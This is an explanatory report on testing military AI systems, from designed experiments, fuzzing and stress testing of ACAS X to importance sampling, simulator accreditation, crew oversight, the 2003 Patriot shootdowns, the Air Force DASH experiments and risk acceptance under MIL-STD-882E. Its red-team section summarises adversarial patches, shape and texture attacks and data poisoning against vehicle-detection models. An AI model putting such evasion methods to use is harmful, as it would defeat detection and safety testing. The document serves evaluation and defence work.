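An army that tests only on representative missions may need more than a thousand flights to see a rare defect once. Testers can often find it sooner by running trials in conditions where the system is likely to fail. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab distinguish between finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Few methods achieve all three, because a search that favours bad conditions no longer shows how often those conditions occur in service.

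| Method | What testers supply | What they get | Does it give a failure rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed experiment | Conditions to vary, each with a few settings | The effect of each condition on the miss rate | For the conditions flown |
| Fuzz testing | Ordinary inputs and ways to distort them | Inputs that make the system fail | No |
| Differential testing | Two or more similar systems | Inputs on which they disagree | No |
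| Adaptive stress testing | A simulator and the probability of each event in it | Likely sequences of events that end in failure | No |
| Importance sampling | The same, with a sampler biased towards failure | A weighted estimate | Yes, if the sampler reaches every kind of failure |
| Attack by a red team | Skilled people with an enemy's means | Attacks that work | Only for the attacks tried |

### Varying several conditions together

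In a designed experiment, testers choose the conditions of every trial in advance so that they can separate the effects of each condition. Suppose they suspect that low sun, camouflage nets and woodland edges each make the drone miss vehicles. A full design tests all eight combinations of these conditions being present or absent, for example with 30 vehicles in each. If the testers changed only one condition at a time, they would never test two of them together.

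Suppose the drone misses 1 of 30 vehicles in each of seven combinations of conditions, but 12 of 30 when low sun, a net and a woodland edge occur together. Changing one condition at a time would have revealed nothing unusual.

The miss rate for the worst combination is 40 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 23 to 59 percent. To estimate the overall miss rate in service, testers have to weight each combination's rate by how often that combination occurs in service, as in any staged test.

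Ten conditions suspected of causing failures, each with two settings, produce 1,024 combinations. Testers therefore usually fly a selected fraction of the combinations first to find which conditions matter most, then test every combination of those few.

### Distorted pictures and disagreeing models

Fuzz testing feeds a program random or unexpected inputs. The Defense Department's manual on AI lists it among the advanced methods for operational tests. With conventional software, a crash is a failure whatever the input was. An image model rarely crashes and returns an answer even for random speckle, so testers need another way to recognise a failure.

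Testers can start with a picture the model gets right and alter it in ways that should not change the answer. DeepTest, a method that Seif and colleagues describe, alters brightness, contrast, position, scale and rotation, using a greedy search that keeps the most promising change at each step and builds on it. A drone's model might find a tank in a darkened picture and in a tilted one, but miss it when the picture is both dark and tilted.

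The search produces a set of pictures that the model gets wrong. If the model fails on 300 of 1,000 altered pictures, its miss rate in service is not 30 percent, because the search chose alterations for their effect, not for how often they occur. Testers also have to check that the altered pictures still fall within the operating envelope, since failing on a picture too dark for anyone to see the tank is not evidence of a defect.

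Differential testing runs similar systems on the same inputs and treats disagreement as a sign of a fault. It suits footage in which nobody has labelled the vehicles. If two models disagree on 400 of 100,000 frames, annotators need to examine only those 400.

Comparing models cannot reveal mistakes that they share. Suppose two models each miss 50 of 1,000 vehicles, and 35 of the missed vehicles are the same. The comparison can expose each model's other 15 misses, but none of the 35. Testers can reduce this problem by comparing the drone's model with one that another developer trained on different pictures.

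DeepXplore, another method in Seif and colleagues' review, compares models while trying to activate as many of a network's internal units as possible, which requires access to the model's internals.

### Searching for near collisions

Adaptive stress testing searches a simulator for sequences of events that lead to failure, and favours the most likely ones. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, software that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They treated the software as a black box, so testers could use the method on a learned system.

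In this simulator, the search program controls how the pilots fly when no instruction is active. A statistical model built from radar records of US airspace supplies the probability of each manoeuvre. Each simulated encounter receives a score:

score = R − d + Σ log p(xₜ)

R is a bonus for a near collision. If the aircraft do not nearly collide, their closest distance, d, counts instead. The last term adds up the log probabilities of the manoeuvres xₜ, so less likely manoeuvres lower the score. The program tries many sequences and returns more often to choices that scored well, which is a form of reinforcement learning.

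The team defined a near collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random sampling found none in the same computing time as the search. In some of the three-aircraft cases, the aircraft sent one another conflicting messages and were all instructed to climb at the same rate, so they drew closer without separating in height. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

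The 18 percent is the share of searches that found a near collision, not the risk of flying with ACAS X. On two large sets of simulated encounters, a later prototype had a near collision in only about 2 to 4 of every 10,000. The other 82 searches did not show that the encounters they covered were safe, because they may have missed a near collision that was possible.

Lee and colleagues also looked for cases in which ACAS X failed but TCAS, the system it was to replace, did not. From 2,700 starting positions they found 28 near collisions, and 39 when they looked for cases in which only TCAS failed. An army could compare a retrained drone model with its predecessor in the same way, to find situations in which the new version performs worse.

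Simulation could not replace flying because the simulated sensors had no noise and the simulated pilots always obeyed after a fixed delay. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes two major developmental flight tests of ACAS Xa, a version for large aircraft, in which crews flew scripted encounters. A nine-month operational evaluation across the United States also preceded deployment.

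### Turning failures into a failure rate

To estimate a failure rate by plain simulation, testers draw each run from the conditions expected in service and count the failures. If the true rate is P and they make N runs, the standard error is about 1/√(N × P) of the rate itself. For a rate of 1 in 10,000 and a standard error of 10 percent:

N = 1 / (0.1² × 0.0001) = 1,000,000

The estimate would then fall within 10 percent of the truth about two times in three. Testers would need nearly four million runs to get that close 95 percent of the time. At one minute per run, even a million runs would take one computer almost two years.

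*Importance sampling* makes failures more common in the simulation and then corrects for the bias:

estimate = (1/N) × Σ f(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ) is 1 if run i fails and 0 otherwise, p(xᵢ) is the probability of that run's conditions in service, and q(xᵢ) is the probability that the testers sampled them. A failure in conditions sampled 500 times as often as they occur in service counts as one five-hundredth of a failure.

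Suppose the drone fails only when wet leaves reflect a low sun. This happens in 1 flight in 1,000, and the drone then fails 10 percent of the time, so its overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000. Testers draw the condition in half of their runs, which gives each failure a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. In 1,900 runs they would expect 95 failures:

95 × 0.002 / 1,900 = 0.0001

The standard error is again 10 percent, but the testers need 1,900 runs instead of a million. On the same computer, the work would take about 32 hours.

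Now suppose the drone also fails in 20 percent of flights through smoke, which make up another 1 in 1,000 flights. The true failure rate is then 3 in 10,000. If the sampler never draws a flight through smoke, the estimate stays near 1 in 10,000. The calculated error still shrinks as the testers add runs, so they grow more confident in a figure that is a third of the true rate.

Testing in smoke very rarely is hardly better. If smoke appears in 1 run in 100,000, there is a 98 percent chance that 1,900 runs will include no smoke. A single failure in smoke would have a weight of 100 and raise the estimate to more than 5 percent. Testers can limit every weight to at most 10 by taking a tenth of their runs from the natural mix of conditions, but they would still need about 150,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure in smoke.

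The best possible sampler would draw only failures, each in proportion to its natural probability. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) explains that nobody can build it directly, because its formula contains the failure rate that testers are trying to find. Practical methods instead learn a sampler from the failures they have already found, and they need many of them. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) obtained more accurate estimates than older methods did on four systems that make decisions in sequence. A sampler that has learned from one kind of failure may still miss another, so *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) calls for samplers that can cover several separate regions.

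### Attack by a red team

A red team is a group authorised to imitate an enemy. At a National Academies workshop, Jane Pinelis of the Defense Department's AI office distinguished a model's robustness to natural changes from its resilience to hostile action (*Testing, Evaluating, and Assessing Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Systems Under Operational Conditions*, 2023). For example, a drone that copes well with rain may still be easy to deceive.

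The department's AI manual requires tests of survivability and lethality to include several kinds of attack. In *data poisoning*, the attacker corrupts the data that developers use to train or test the model. In *evasion*, the attacker alters the input so that the system gives a wrong answer. Testers must also consider attempts to extract information from the system.

The team starts with what an enemy could plausibly know and reach. It chooses a goal, such as hiding a vehicle, tries out attacks on stored images, and tests the most promising ones in the field. It can report how often each attack worked, but not how often the drone will fail in war, because that depends on what the enemy decides to do, and there is no natural probability for those decisions by which to weight the results.

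*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) tested printed patterns designed to make an image model less confident that a car was present. On stored overhead images, the model's mean average precision, a score that combines precision and recall over many cut-offs, fell from 56 percent to 11 percent or less. Random patterns reduced it to between 20 and 40 percent. When the patterns were on the car itself, random ones caused most of the drop that the designed ones did.

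The researchers then filmed real cars from a tall building and from a drone. On stored pictures, patterns around the car had reduced the model's confidence by up to 86 percent, compared with 73 percent for patterns on the car. In footage from the building, patterns on the car were more effective, reducing confidence by 66 to 80 percent, compared with 25 to 57 percent for patterns around it. Testers who relied on stored pictures would have misjudged which attack was stronger in that footage.

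Woo and Lee had full knowledge of the model, which an enemy might not have. They also used only three cars, and the 5,225 frames from the building are about three and a half minutes of video. The results show that the attack can work outside a computer, but not how often it would succeed against another model, from another height or in other weather. *AdvScene* (2026) addresses part of this gap by reconstructing real scenes in a computer, so testers can check whether an attack still works as the viewpoint and distance change.

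Carnegie Mellon University and the Army's research laboratory have studied attacks under practical limits, such as restricting the colours and area an attacker can change. Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues (2024) found in *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* that changing a vehicle's shape and surface together deceived models more effectively than changing either alone. A red team that tried only painted patterns could therefore underestimate the danger.

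A model can also resist attack for a bad reason. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) examined models that identify targets in radar images and found that some relied too heavily on the background, so altering the target had little effect on them. Such a model could score well against a red team and then fail when the same vehicle stood on different ground. Testers should therefore also check whether the model's answer changes when they replace the background.

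Experience with complete military systems is scarce. DARPA began *SABER*, a programme to build a red team for battlefield AI, on the premise that nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, so the risks "remain largely unknown". The team is to assess ground and air systems that could enter service within one to three years. DARPA (2025) set out to test whether a team that combines physical, AI, cyber and electronic warfare techniques assesses such systems better than a team without them. In February 2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics reported a $3.9 million SABER contract for BAE Systems.

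### Simulators and how testers check them

Much of this searching takes place in simulation, which the Defense Department divides into three kinds. In *live* simulation, real people operate real equipment, as on a test range. In *virtual* simulation, real people operate simulated equipment, such as a flight simulator. In *constructive* simulation, simulated people operate simulated equipment.

A test can combine the real system with simulation. The drone might fly over a real range while a second crew controls a simulated drone beside it, and a computer might add an enemy column to the video. The department's AI manual requires testers to combine the two so that they can explore failures safely. They could, for example, cut the radio link over a simulated town.

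The Defense Department's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) sets out the rules for trusting a simulator. *Verification* checks that the developers built the simulator they intended. *Validation* checks that it matches the real world closely enough for its purpose, and *accreditation* is the official decision to use it for that purpose. For operational tests, the operational test agency makes that decision, and it must decide at the start how much uncertainty it will accept.

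The simulator's managers first list the outputs they will compare with reality and the conditions they will vary. They then predict the result of a live trial, testers run the trial under matching conditions, and the managers use any difference to improve the simulator. They must not validate the simulator with data they used to build or adjust it, for the same reason that a model should not be evaluated on its training images.

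Live trials are expensive, so the manual recommends methods such as *space-filling designs*, which spread a limited number of trials across the whole range of heights, sun angles and other conditions. It also requires testers to calculate how many trials are enough. Suppose a simulator predicts a miss rate of 4 percent, and testers will reject the simulator if the drone misses five or more of 40 real vehicles. They would reject an accurate simulator only 2 percent of the time. But if the real miss rate were 8 percent, they would catch the error only 21 percent of the time. If they used 400 vehicles and rejected the simulator at 25 or more misses, they would catch it about 92 percent of the time.

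A simulator's accreditation covers only the stated use and part of the operating envelope. Where no live data exists for part of the envelope, testers can validate parts of the simulator separately or use well-established physical laws to extend the results, but they may have to leave that part of the envelope unaccredited. Physical laws help more with a drone's flight path than with its image model.

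The manual also separates random error, which shrinks as testers add runs, from systematic error, which does not. If simulated woods are tidier than real ones, a million runs will give a precise estimate of how the drone performs in the simulation, but they won't correct for the difference between simulated and real woods.

### Missing ranges and threat models

DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, the test director's findings for fiscal 2025, describes serious shortages of the facilities these methods need. For autonomous systems, it calls on the department to invest in a "credible synthetic range", which would connect real hardware and software to simulated operational conditions. Testers could then search for failures on the drone's actual computer, running its compressed model, without risking an aircraft.

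Unmanned systems also need real test ranges. DOT&E asks for safe areas where several systems can operate together, with available radio frequencies, instruments to record the effect on the mission, and up-to-date stand-ins for enemy systems. For enemy air defences, the office wants movable mock-ups with accurate reflectivity, coatings, camouflage and decoys. A drone tested against mock-ups with the wrong coating could pass and then miss the real air defences.

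Threat models, which simulate enemy weapons, are scarce too. Recent shipboard electronic warfare programmes had only two that the intelligence community had validated for operational testing. Even a search through thousands of variations on two threats may reveal nothing about a third. The office adds that major adversaries are developing weapons faster than the department can produce validated, detailed models of them.

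In its *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024), the Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary, had already urged the department to modernise its test facilities and develop test methods alongside new technologies. DOT&E also wants more cyber red teams and more people skilled in software integration and data analysis. It plans to study the effects of recent cuts to the test workforce.

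## Testing the operator and the system together

Testers who know when the drone's model fails also have to find out how its crew responds. The crew can make a mediocre model useful by noticing its mistakes, or lose the benefit of a good one by no longer searching because the model is running. Acceptance therefore covers the drone and its crew together, as does the definition of operational effectiveness.

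### What testers must measure

The Defense Department's manual on AI requires operational testers to establish what the people and the system are meant to do together and what might stop them. Testers measure how often the system performs its tasks correctly, how often it does something unintended, how quickly it responds and how much work it can handle. They also evaluate its controls and the instructions that users receive. Other measures concern the crew's ability to act as a safeguard:

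| What testers evaluate | A possible test with the drone |
|---|---|
| Whether users can predict and interpret the system's actions | Show crews 40 scenes, ask whether the model will find the vehicle in each, and compare their answers with the results |
| Whether they can still do so when it leaves its envelope | Fly into thickening fog and record when the crew stops relying on the model |
| Whether they recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it | Insert a false report and time how long the crew takes to reject it |
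| Whether they have confidence in the system | Compare how often crews accept correct reports and false ones |

Here too, the army must work out the required values from the mission. Suppose an armed version of the drone attacks eight seconds after it reports a target unless the operator cancels. An operator who needs three seconds to notice the report, four to check the picture and two to cancel is a second too late. The criterion should set the share of crews who must react in time, not their average time.

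### The arithmetic of human backup

Suppose the model misses 5 percent of vehicles and the crew, watching the same video, catches 90 percent of those misses:

5% × (1 − 0.9) = 0.5%

The crew's detection rate has to be measured on the vehicles that the drone's model misses. Testers may have measured it on all vehicles, and it may be lower on the misses because some vehicles, such as a tank under a net in deep shadow, are hard for both the model and a person to see. If the model misses 5 percent of vehicles and the crew catches 90 percent of those, 0.5 percent of vehicles remain undetected, a tenth as many as with the model alone. If the crew catches only half of the model's misses, 2.5 percent remain undetected, five times as many as with the 90 percent rate.

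A crew's overall detection rate can hide how poorly it backs up the model. For example, a model might find 950 of 1,000 vehicles, and a crew searching without it might find 900, including only 25 of the 50 that the model misses. The crew would then detect 90 percent of all vehicles but only 50 percent of those for which the model needs a backup.

Crews can also overrule the model when it is right. If *m* is the model's miss rate, *c* the share of its misses that the crew catches and *d* the share of its correct reports that the crew wrongly rejects, then:

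combined miss rate = m × (1 − c) + (1 − m) × d

With *m* at 5 percent, *c* at 50 percent and *d* at 3 percent, the combined rate is 5.35 percent. The army would then miss fewer vehicles if it sent the model's reports straight to the unit, but the unit would also receive every false alarm.

Measuring *c* takes a large test because a good model misses few vehicles. If the model misses 50 of 1,000 vehicles and the crew catches 25 of those, the 95 percent confidence interval for the crew's catch rate is 36 to 64 percent. Testers can collect more misses by replaying stored video of vehicles the model failed to find, but a crew that sees frequent errors may watch more closely than it would in service.

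### Why a short test overstates vigilance

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) quotes an Army general who asked how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked with the Patriot air defence system for more than 35 years. He considers it unrealistic to expect sustained vigilance from people who monitor automated systems. Long periods without a failure make them complacent, and operators who have only been watching take longer to notice a problem and regain control.

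A short test can expose the crew to errors far more often than service would. Suppose the drone's model makes a serious error once in 200 hours of service, and testers insert four errors into a two-hour session. The crew then meets errors 400 times as often as it would in service. The crew also knows that evaluators are watching and that something is likely to go wrong.

A more realistic test would use full shifts, crews with ordinary training and a few weeks' experience of the system, and one error at an unpredictable time. Because each crew can be properly surprised only once, testers would need 29 crews, all of which caught the error, to show with 95 percent confidence that crews catch at least 90 percent of such errors. With one eight-hour shift per crew, the test would take 232 hours.

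Such a test also has to detect *automation bias*, which is unwarranted reliance on an automated system. Even skilled operators can show this bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concludes that interface design can contribute to it among pilots.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. Like the drone's crew, Patriot's operators had to watch a machine classify objects and step in when it was wrong, although Patriot's engagement logic was not learned from data.

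Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot worked lower down, where the sky was crowded and objects were easier to confuse, so when it entered service in 1984 the Army told crews not to use the automatic mode.

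That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews needed the automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scud missiles in time. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army emerged from the war confident in the system. Hawley warned of the risks in a 1992 paper, but it had no effect. The Army then reduced operator training and used less experienced crews. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's programme for fitting equipment to soldiers, describes a culture of "trusting the system without question".

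In March 2003 a Patriot system misclassified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot's operators had less than ten seconds to decide whether to fire. The battery destroyed the aircraft, killing both crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams (MIT Technology Review, *Preventing "Fratricide"*, 2005).

Commanders responded by keeping launchers on standby so that somebody would take a second look before a launch, but the batteries stayed in automatic mode. Soon afterwards, electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer meant only to prepare, and either did not know or did not remember that a ready launcher would fire automatically. One launcher fired an interceptor. There was no missile to hit, but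 the interceptor's seeker detected a US Navy F/A-18, and the strike killed the pilot, Nathan White.

US batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft in the war, so 18 percent of their engagements were against friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005) judged eight of the missile engagements successful and the ninth probably so. It also counted about 41,000 coalition flights, so the two shootdowns amount to about one per 20,500 flights. By the rule of three, testers would need about 61,500 flights without a shootdown to rule out a rate that high.

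### What the reviews found about testing

The failures behind the shootdowns were easier to find than one would expect from that figure, because earlier trials had already exposed some of them. The Defense Science Board found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. The Board also blamed weak links between air defence systems and a largely automatic way of operating, which suited heavy missile attacks but not conditions when many friendly aircraft were flying.

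According to Hawley, operational tests had shown that Patriot misclassified aircraft, but developers did not fully correct the problem and trainers did not teach crews about it. The Army assumed that operators would compensate, but this was "never verified empirically during testing".

Hawley traced this to how the Army tested. Testers concentrated on hardware and software, treated soldiers' performance as secondary and relied heavily on questionnaires, in which operators new to a system cannot report weaknesses they don't know about. When human errors appeared, officials often called them training problems to fix later, and then mostly left them unfixed.

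In 2006 the Army tested new software meant to correct the faults seen in Iraq. The test unit was not trained well enough, and simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still too frequent. Those who requested the software's release mostly ignored these results. Better testing alone would not have been enough, because officials also had to act on the results.

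The reviewers disagreed about how far people could solve the problem. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, and an Army inquiry recommended reprimanding the officer who had failed to stop the second engagement. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. By 2017 he also doubted that anyone could reliably supervise such a complex automated system, though he accepted that a mass missile attack would overwhelm a crew without one. The Army had by then added checks on firing decisions and taught operators to question the system's classifications, but similar errors still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

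### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) is a series of experiments on whether software can help crews plan attacks faster. It began in Las Vegas in April 2025. In the second and third rounds, six companies and one military team built tools for operators to try. The third round included Canadian and British operators.

Deb Henley, a public affairs writer in one of the Air Force's wings, wrote the service's own accounts of the experiments. *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* covers the second round, and *Human-machine teaming in battle management* covers the third. *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* describes MASH, a larger experiment in May 2026 that linked tools for three tasks in sequence. *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* covers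 another DASH, which followed in July.

| Experiment | Task for the software | Speed | Share of plans judged usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, 2025 | Choose the best weapon for a target | Under 10 seconds | Similar to people; 70 percent in one case |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Draft a full course of action | Under 1 minute, against about 19 for people | 97 percent for the best tool, 48 percent for people |
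| MASH, May 2026 | Recommend actions against a target, choose weapons and draft courses of action | Five or six tasks in the time of one, by one captain's estimate | No figure given |
| DASH, July 2026 | Recommend actions and draft courses of action | No figure given | No figure given |

The DASH 3 result compares the best tool with typical human performance, which favours the tools. If seven equally good tools each produced usable plans 85 percent of the time, and judges checked 30 plans from each, the best would score about 93 percent on average through luck alone. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that Air Force training does not typically cover the scenario used, which may have lowered the human score.

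The simulation could not fully represent weather, so staff introduced its effects by hand, such as by announcing that an airfield had closed. Weather matters here because software in earlier experiments had given wrong answers when nobody supplied it with weather data, an officer told DefenseScoop (*Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series*, 2025).

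Faster planning also leaves more to check. In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Checking 6,000 solutions at ten seconds each would take one person almost 17 hours. Major General Robert Claude told Breaking Defense (2025) that, "for the foreseeable future", a human would have to confirm that such plans were viable.

The published figures do not show how well operators distinguished usable plans from unusable ones. Of the best tool's plans, 3 percent were unusable. To decide on acceptance, the Air Force would need to know how many of those the operators rejected, and how many usable plans they rejected by mistake. Henley reports that operators' trust grew during DASH 3, which is welcome only if they came to trust usable plans more than unusable ones.

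Linked tools need more checking because each stage can introduce errors. If each of MASH's three stages were right 97 percent of the time, independently, all three would be right only 91 percent of the time. The captain's estimate also compares his team's work using the tool with the team's work a week earlier, so practice may explain part of the gain. In July 2026 the experiment's director told DefenseScoop that data analysis was continuing (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026).

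These were experiments with prototypes, not operational tests. In MASH, the developers sat directly behind the operators and changed the software in response to their comments. This helps improve a tool but reveals little about how a crew would manage without the developers.

### The 2026 dispute over targeting

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Critics worry that software may propose targets faster than people can verify them. Patriot's history gives this concern some support. Rules had long required "positive human control" of such systems, but Hawley found that nobody had clearly defined it, and that officials would consider little more than "a warm body at the system's control station"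 enough to satisfy it.

Before the hearing, military officers had argued for faster tools. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the DASH experiments, said the tools improve speed and accuracy while people still make the final decisions. Captain Dennis Williams, a Canadian participant, argued that they free up time for the human aspects of war. According to Seck (2026), in *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command credited an AI tool with saving many aircraft in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 US campaign against Iran.

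His account confirms that US forces used machine learning in combat, but the number of aircraft saved is his own assessment, and it does not concern the checking of targets. Oliverio's report links the critics' warning to a deadly strike on a school in Iran. The strike alone does not establish the allegations that software proposed the target or that officers had too little time to check it.

Much of the disagreement is about how armed forces use the time they save. If software drafts a plan in one minute instead of 19, a commander can spend the other 18 checking it or ask for more plans. Suppose 2 percent of proposed targets are wrong. An officer who reviews six an hour has ten minutes for each and catches 90 percent of the errors, while one who reviews 60 has a minute for each and catches half. The first approves a wrong target about once in 83 hours, and the second about once in 100 minutes.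 Reviewing ten times as many targets an hour therefore leads to 50 times as many wrong approvals.

Testers can measure how fast officers can reliably review targets by placing known errors among the proposed targets and increasing the pace until officers miss too many. The army could then make the highest acceptable pace part of the operating envelope, so anyone who wanted to approve targets faster would need more reviewers or a new test.

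## Lists of known failure modes

A limit on how fast officers may approve targets is a condition of use based on a test result. Armies need to record such conditions, together with the failures that made them necessary. A *failure-mode inventory* is a maintained list of the ways a system has failed or is expected to fail. It records the conditions under which each failure occurs, its consequences and the measures taken against it.

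For a learned system, a list of known failure modes partly replaces the specification that conventional software would have. Nobody specified in advance how the drone's model should treat a camouflage net in evening light, but once testers find that the model handles it badly, the army can at least set out when crews may rely on the drone.

### One entry, from discovery to signature

In the designed experiment described earlier, the drone missed 12 of 30 vehicles when low sun, a net and a woodland edge occurred together, but 1 in 30 in each other combination. A drone with this defect could still pass its acceptance test. If a quarter of the vehicles at woodland edges in low sun are under nets, the drone would miss about 12.5 percent of the vehicles in that setting, which is within the 15 percent limit.

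Testers first repeat the trial, because the worst of eight measured miss rates tends to be too high. Suppose the drone misses 21 of 60 vehicles in the repeat trial, or 35 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 23 to 48 percent. The testers save the video and record which version of the model the drone was running.

The description has to be precise enough for a crew to act on, and "low sun" is too vague. If further flights show that the misses become common when the sun is less than 15 degrees above the horizon, the entry should give that figure. It should state any guess about the cause separately, such as that the net's shadow looks like undergrowth. Crews who believe a wrong guess will misjudge which other conditions are dangerous.

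The severity is high, because a platoon that believes a wood is clear could drive into a tank. To estimate the likelihood, an analyst multiplies five factors:

5% × 20% × 35% × 50% × 10% = 0.0175% per mission

These are the share of missions flown at woodland edges in low sun, and the chances that a vehicle is there under a net, that the model misses it, that the crew misses it too, and that a unit then enters without another check and people in it are killed. Over the 200 missions one drone might fly in its life, the probability of such deaths is about 3.4 percent.

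The next step is mitigation, for which MIL-STD-882E, the Defense Department's system safety standard, ranks design changes first, then added safety devices, then warnings, and last procedures and training. Retraining the model on more pictures of nets in low sun would be a design change, but the new model may have other weaknesses. Until it has passed its tests, the army can issue a restriction that forbids units to treat a woodland edge as clear when the sun is below 15 degrees, unless a patrol or another sensor has searched it.

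The entry should state how much the restriction limits the drone's use. At 50 degrees north, it applies for about three of the 12 daylight hours in late March, but for more than five of the eight in late December. An army that bought the drone to search woodland edges in daylight would lose most of that use in midwinter. Finally, a named official signs to accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the restriction in place.

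### Who may accept the risk

Under MIL-STD-882E (2012), the severity and probability of a mishap determine how senior that official must be. A mishap is an unintended event that causes death, injury or damage. A missed enemy tank is mainly a shortfall in effectiveness, but an army could use the same scales to rank it. The standard applies more directly to an armed drone that might attack a farmer's tractor.

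A *catastrophic* mishap causes death, permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. A *critical* one causes permanent partial disability or puts at least three people in hospital, a *marginal* one makes someone miss at least a day of work, and a *negligible* one does less harm. The standard sets lower financial thresholds for the lesser categories. The percentages below are the standard's example values for the life of one item.

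| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: 10% or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: 1% to 10% | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: 0.1% to 1% | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: 0.0001% to 0.1% | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: below 0.0001% | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Only the service's senior acquisition executive may accept a high risk. An official at the level of a programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, may accept a serious one, and the programme manager may accept the rest. A user representative must agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk.

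Without the restriction, the drone has a 3.4 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome, which is a high risk. If units obey the restriction 99 percent of the time, the probability falls to 0.035 percent and the risk drops from high to serious. If they obey it 95 percent of the time, the probability is 0.17 percent and the risk is still high. Unless the army measures how often units obey, who has to sign for the risk will depend on a guess, and a programme office under time pressure has a reason to assume 99 percent.

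According to the standard, the failure probability of a single software function is hard to determine and cannot be based on historical data. The standard therefore adds a second scale, which classifies software by how much control it has.

| Control category | What the software does | Example with the drone |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware, and nobody can intervene in time | Attacks after eight seconds, though an operator needs nine to cancel |
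| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls it, but leaves time for a safeguard or an operator to intervene | Attacks after 30 seconds unless the operator cancels |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone else must complete, or has several independent backups | Proposes an attack that the operator must order |
| 4. Influential | Supplies information for decisions | Reports vehicles to the crew |
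| 5. No safety impact | Has no effect on safety | Sorts old video after landing |

The category and the severity together determine how much analysis and testing the programme must do. If a catastrophic mishap is possible, software in the first two categories needs in-depth safety testing and analysis of its requirements, architecture, design and code. Software in the fourth category needs the same testing, but analysis of only its requirements and architecture.

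Analysing code reveals few of a learned function's weaknesses, because they lie in the trained parameters. The standard requires a programme that doesn't complete the tasks at the top level to record the software's contribution to risk as high. The manager must then decide whether to pay for the missing work or ask for formal acceptance of a high risk. Applied strictly, this rule would send many armed learned systems to the service's acquisition executive for acceptance, which is reasonable when nobody can complete the analysis.

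### Why the probability column is hard to fill

A manufacturer can run hundreds of pumps until they break and use the results to predict how often similar pumps will fail. In the calculation for the drone, only the miss rates of the model and the crew come from such tests. The other three factors are assumptions about where the army will fly the drone, what the enemy will do and how units will use the reports.

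Errors in the assumptions can matter far more than errors in the measurements. Within the confidence interval for the model's miss rate, the result could be about a third higher or lower. But if an enemy learned of the weakness and put a vehicle under a net at every woodland edge in low sun, the second factor would rise from 20 to 100 percent. The risk would then be high again, even if units obeyed the restriction 99 times in 100.

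Testers cannot check the final figure directly either. By the rule of three, they would need about 600,000 missions without such an event to show that its probability is below 0.1 percent over 200 missions. The Defense Department's manual on AI calls for mission-based risk assessments that quantify risks only "where possible".

A figure for one drone also does not show how failures can cluster when a fleet shares a model. If each of 500 drones has a 3.4 percent chance of such an event, about 17 would be expected over the fleet's life. Because the drones share one weakness, many of those events could come in the first days of a war.

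A more honest entry would separate what testers measured from what analysts assumed. It would give the 35 percent miss rate with its interval, list the assumptions about exposure beside it, and treat any condition an enemy can create as certain to occur. The last rule overstates some risks, but it prevents a programme from lowering its estimate of a risk by assuming the enemy will not notice the weakness.

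### Where the entries come from

The drone's entry in the list came from a test flight. Engineers also try to predict failures before flight testing begins, and soldiers report others after testing ends.

| Instrument | What it captures | What it misses in a learned system |
|---|---|---|
| Failure modes and effects analysis | How the failure of each part affects the whole | Failures in which every part works as built |
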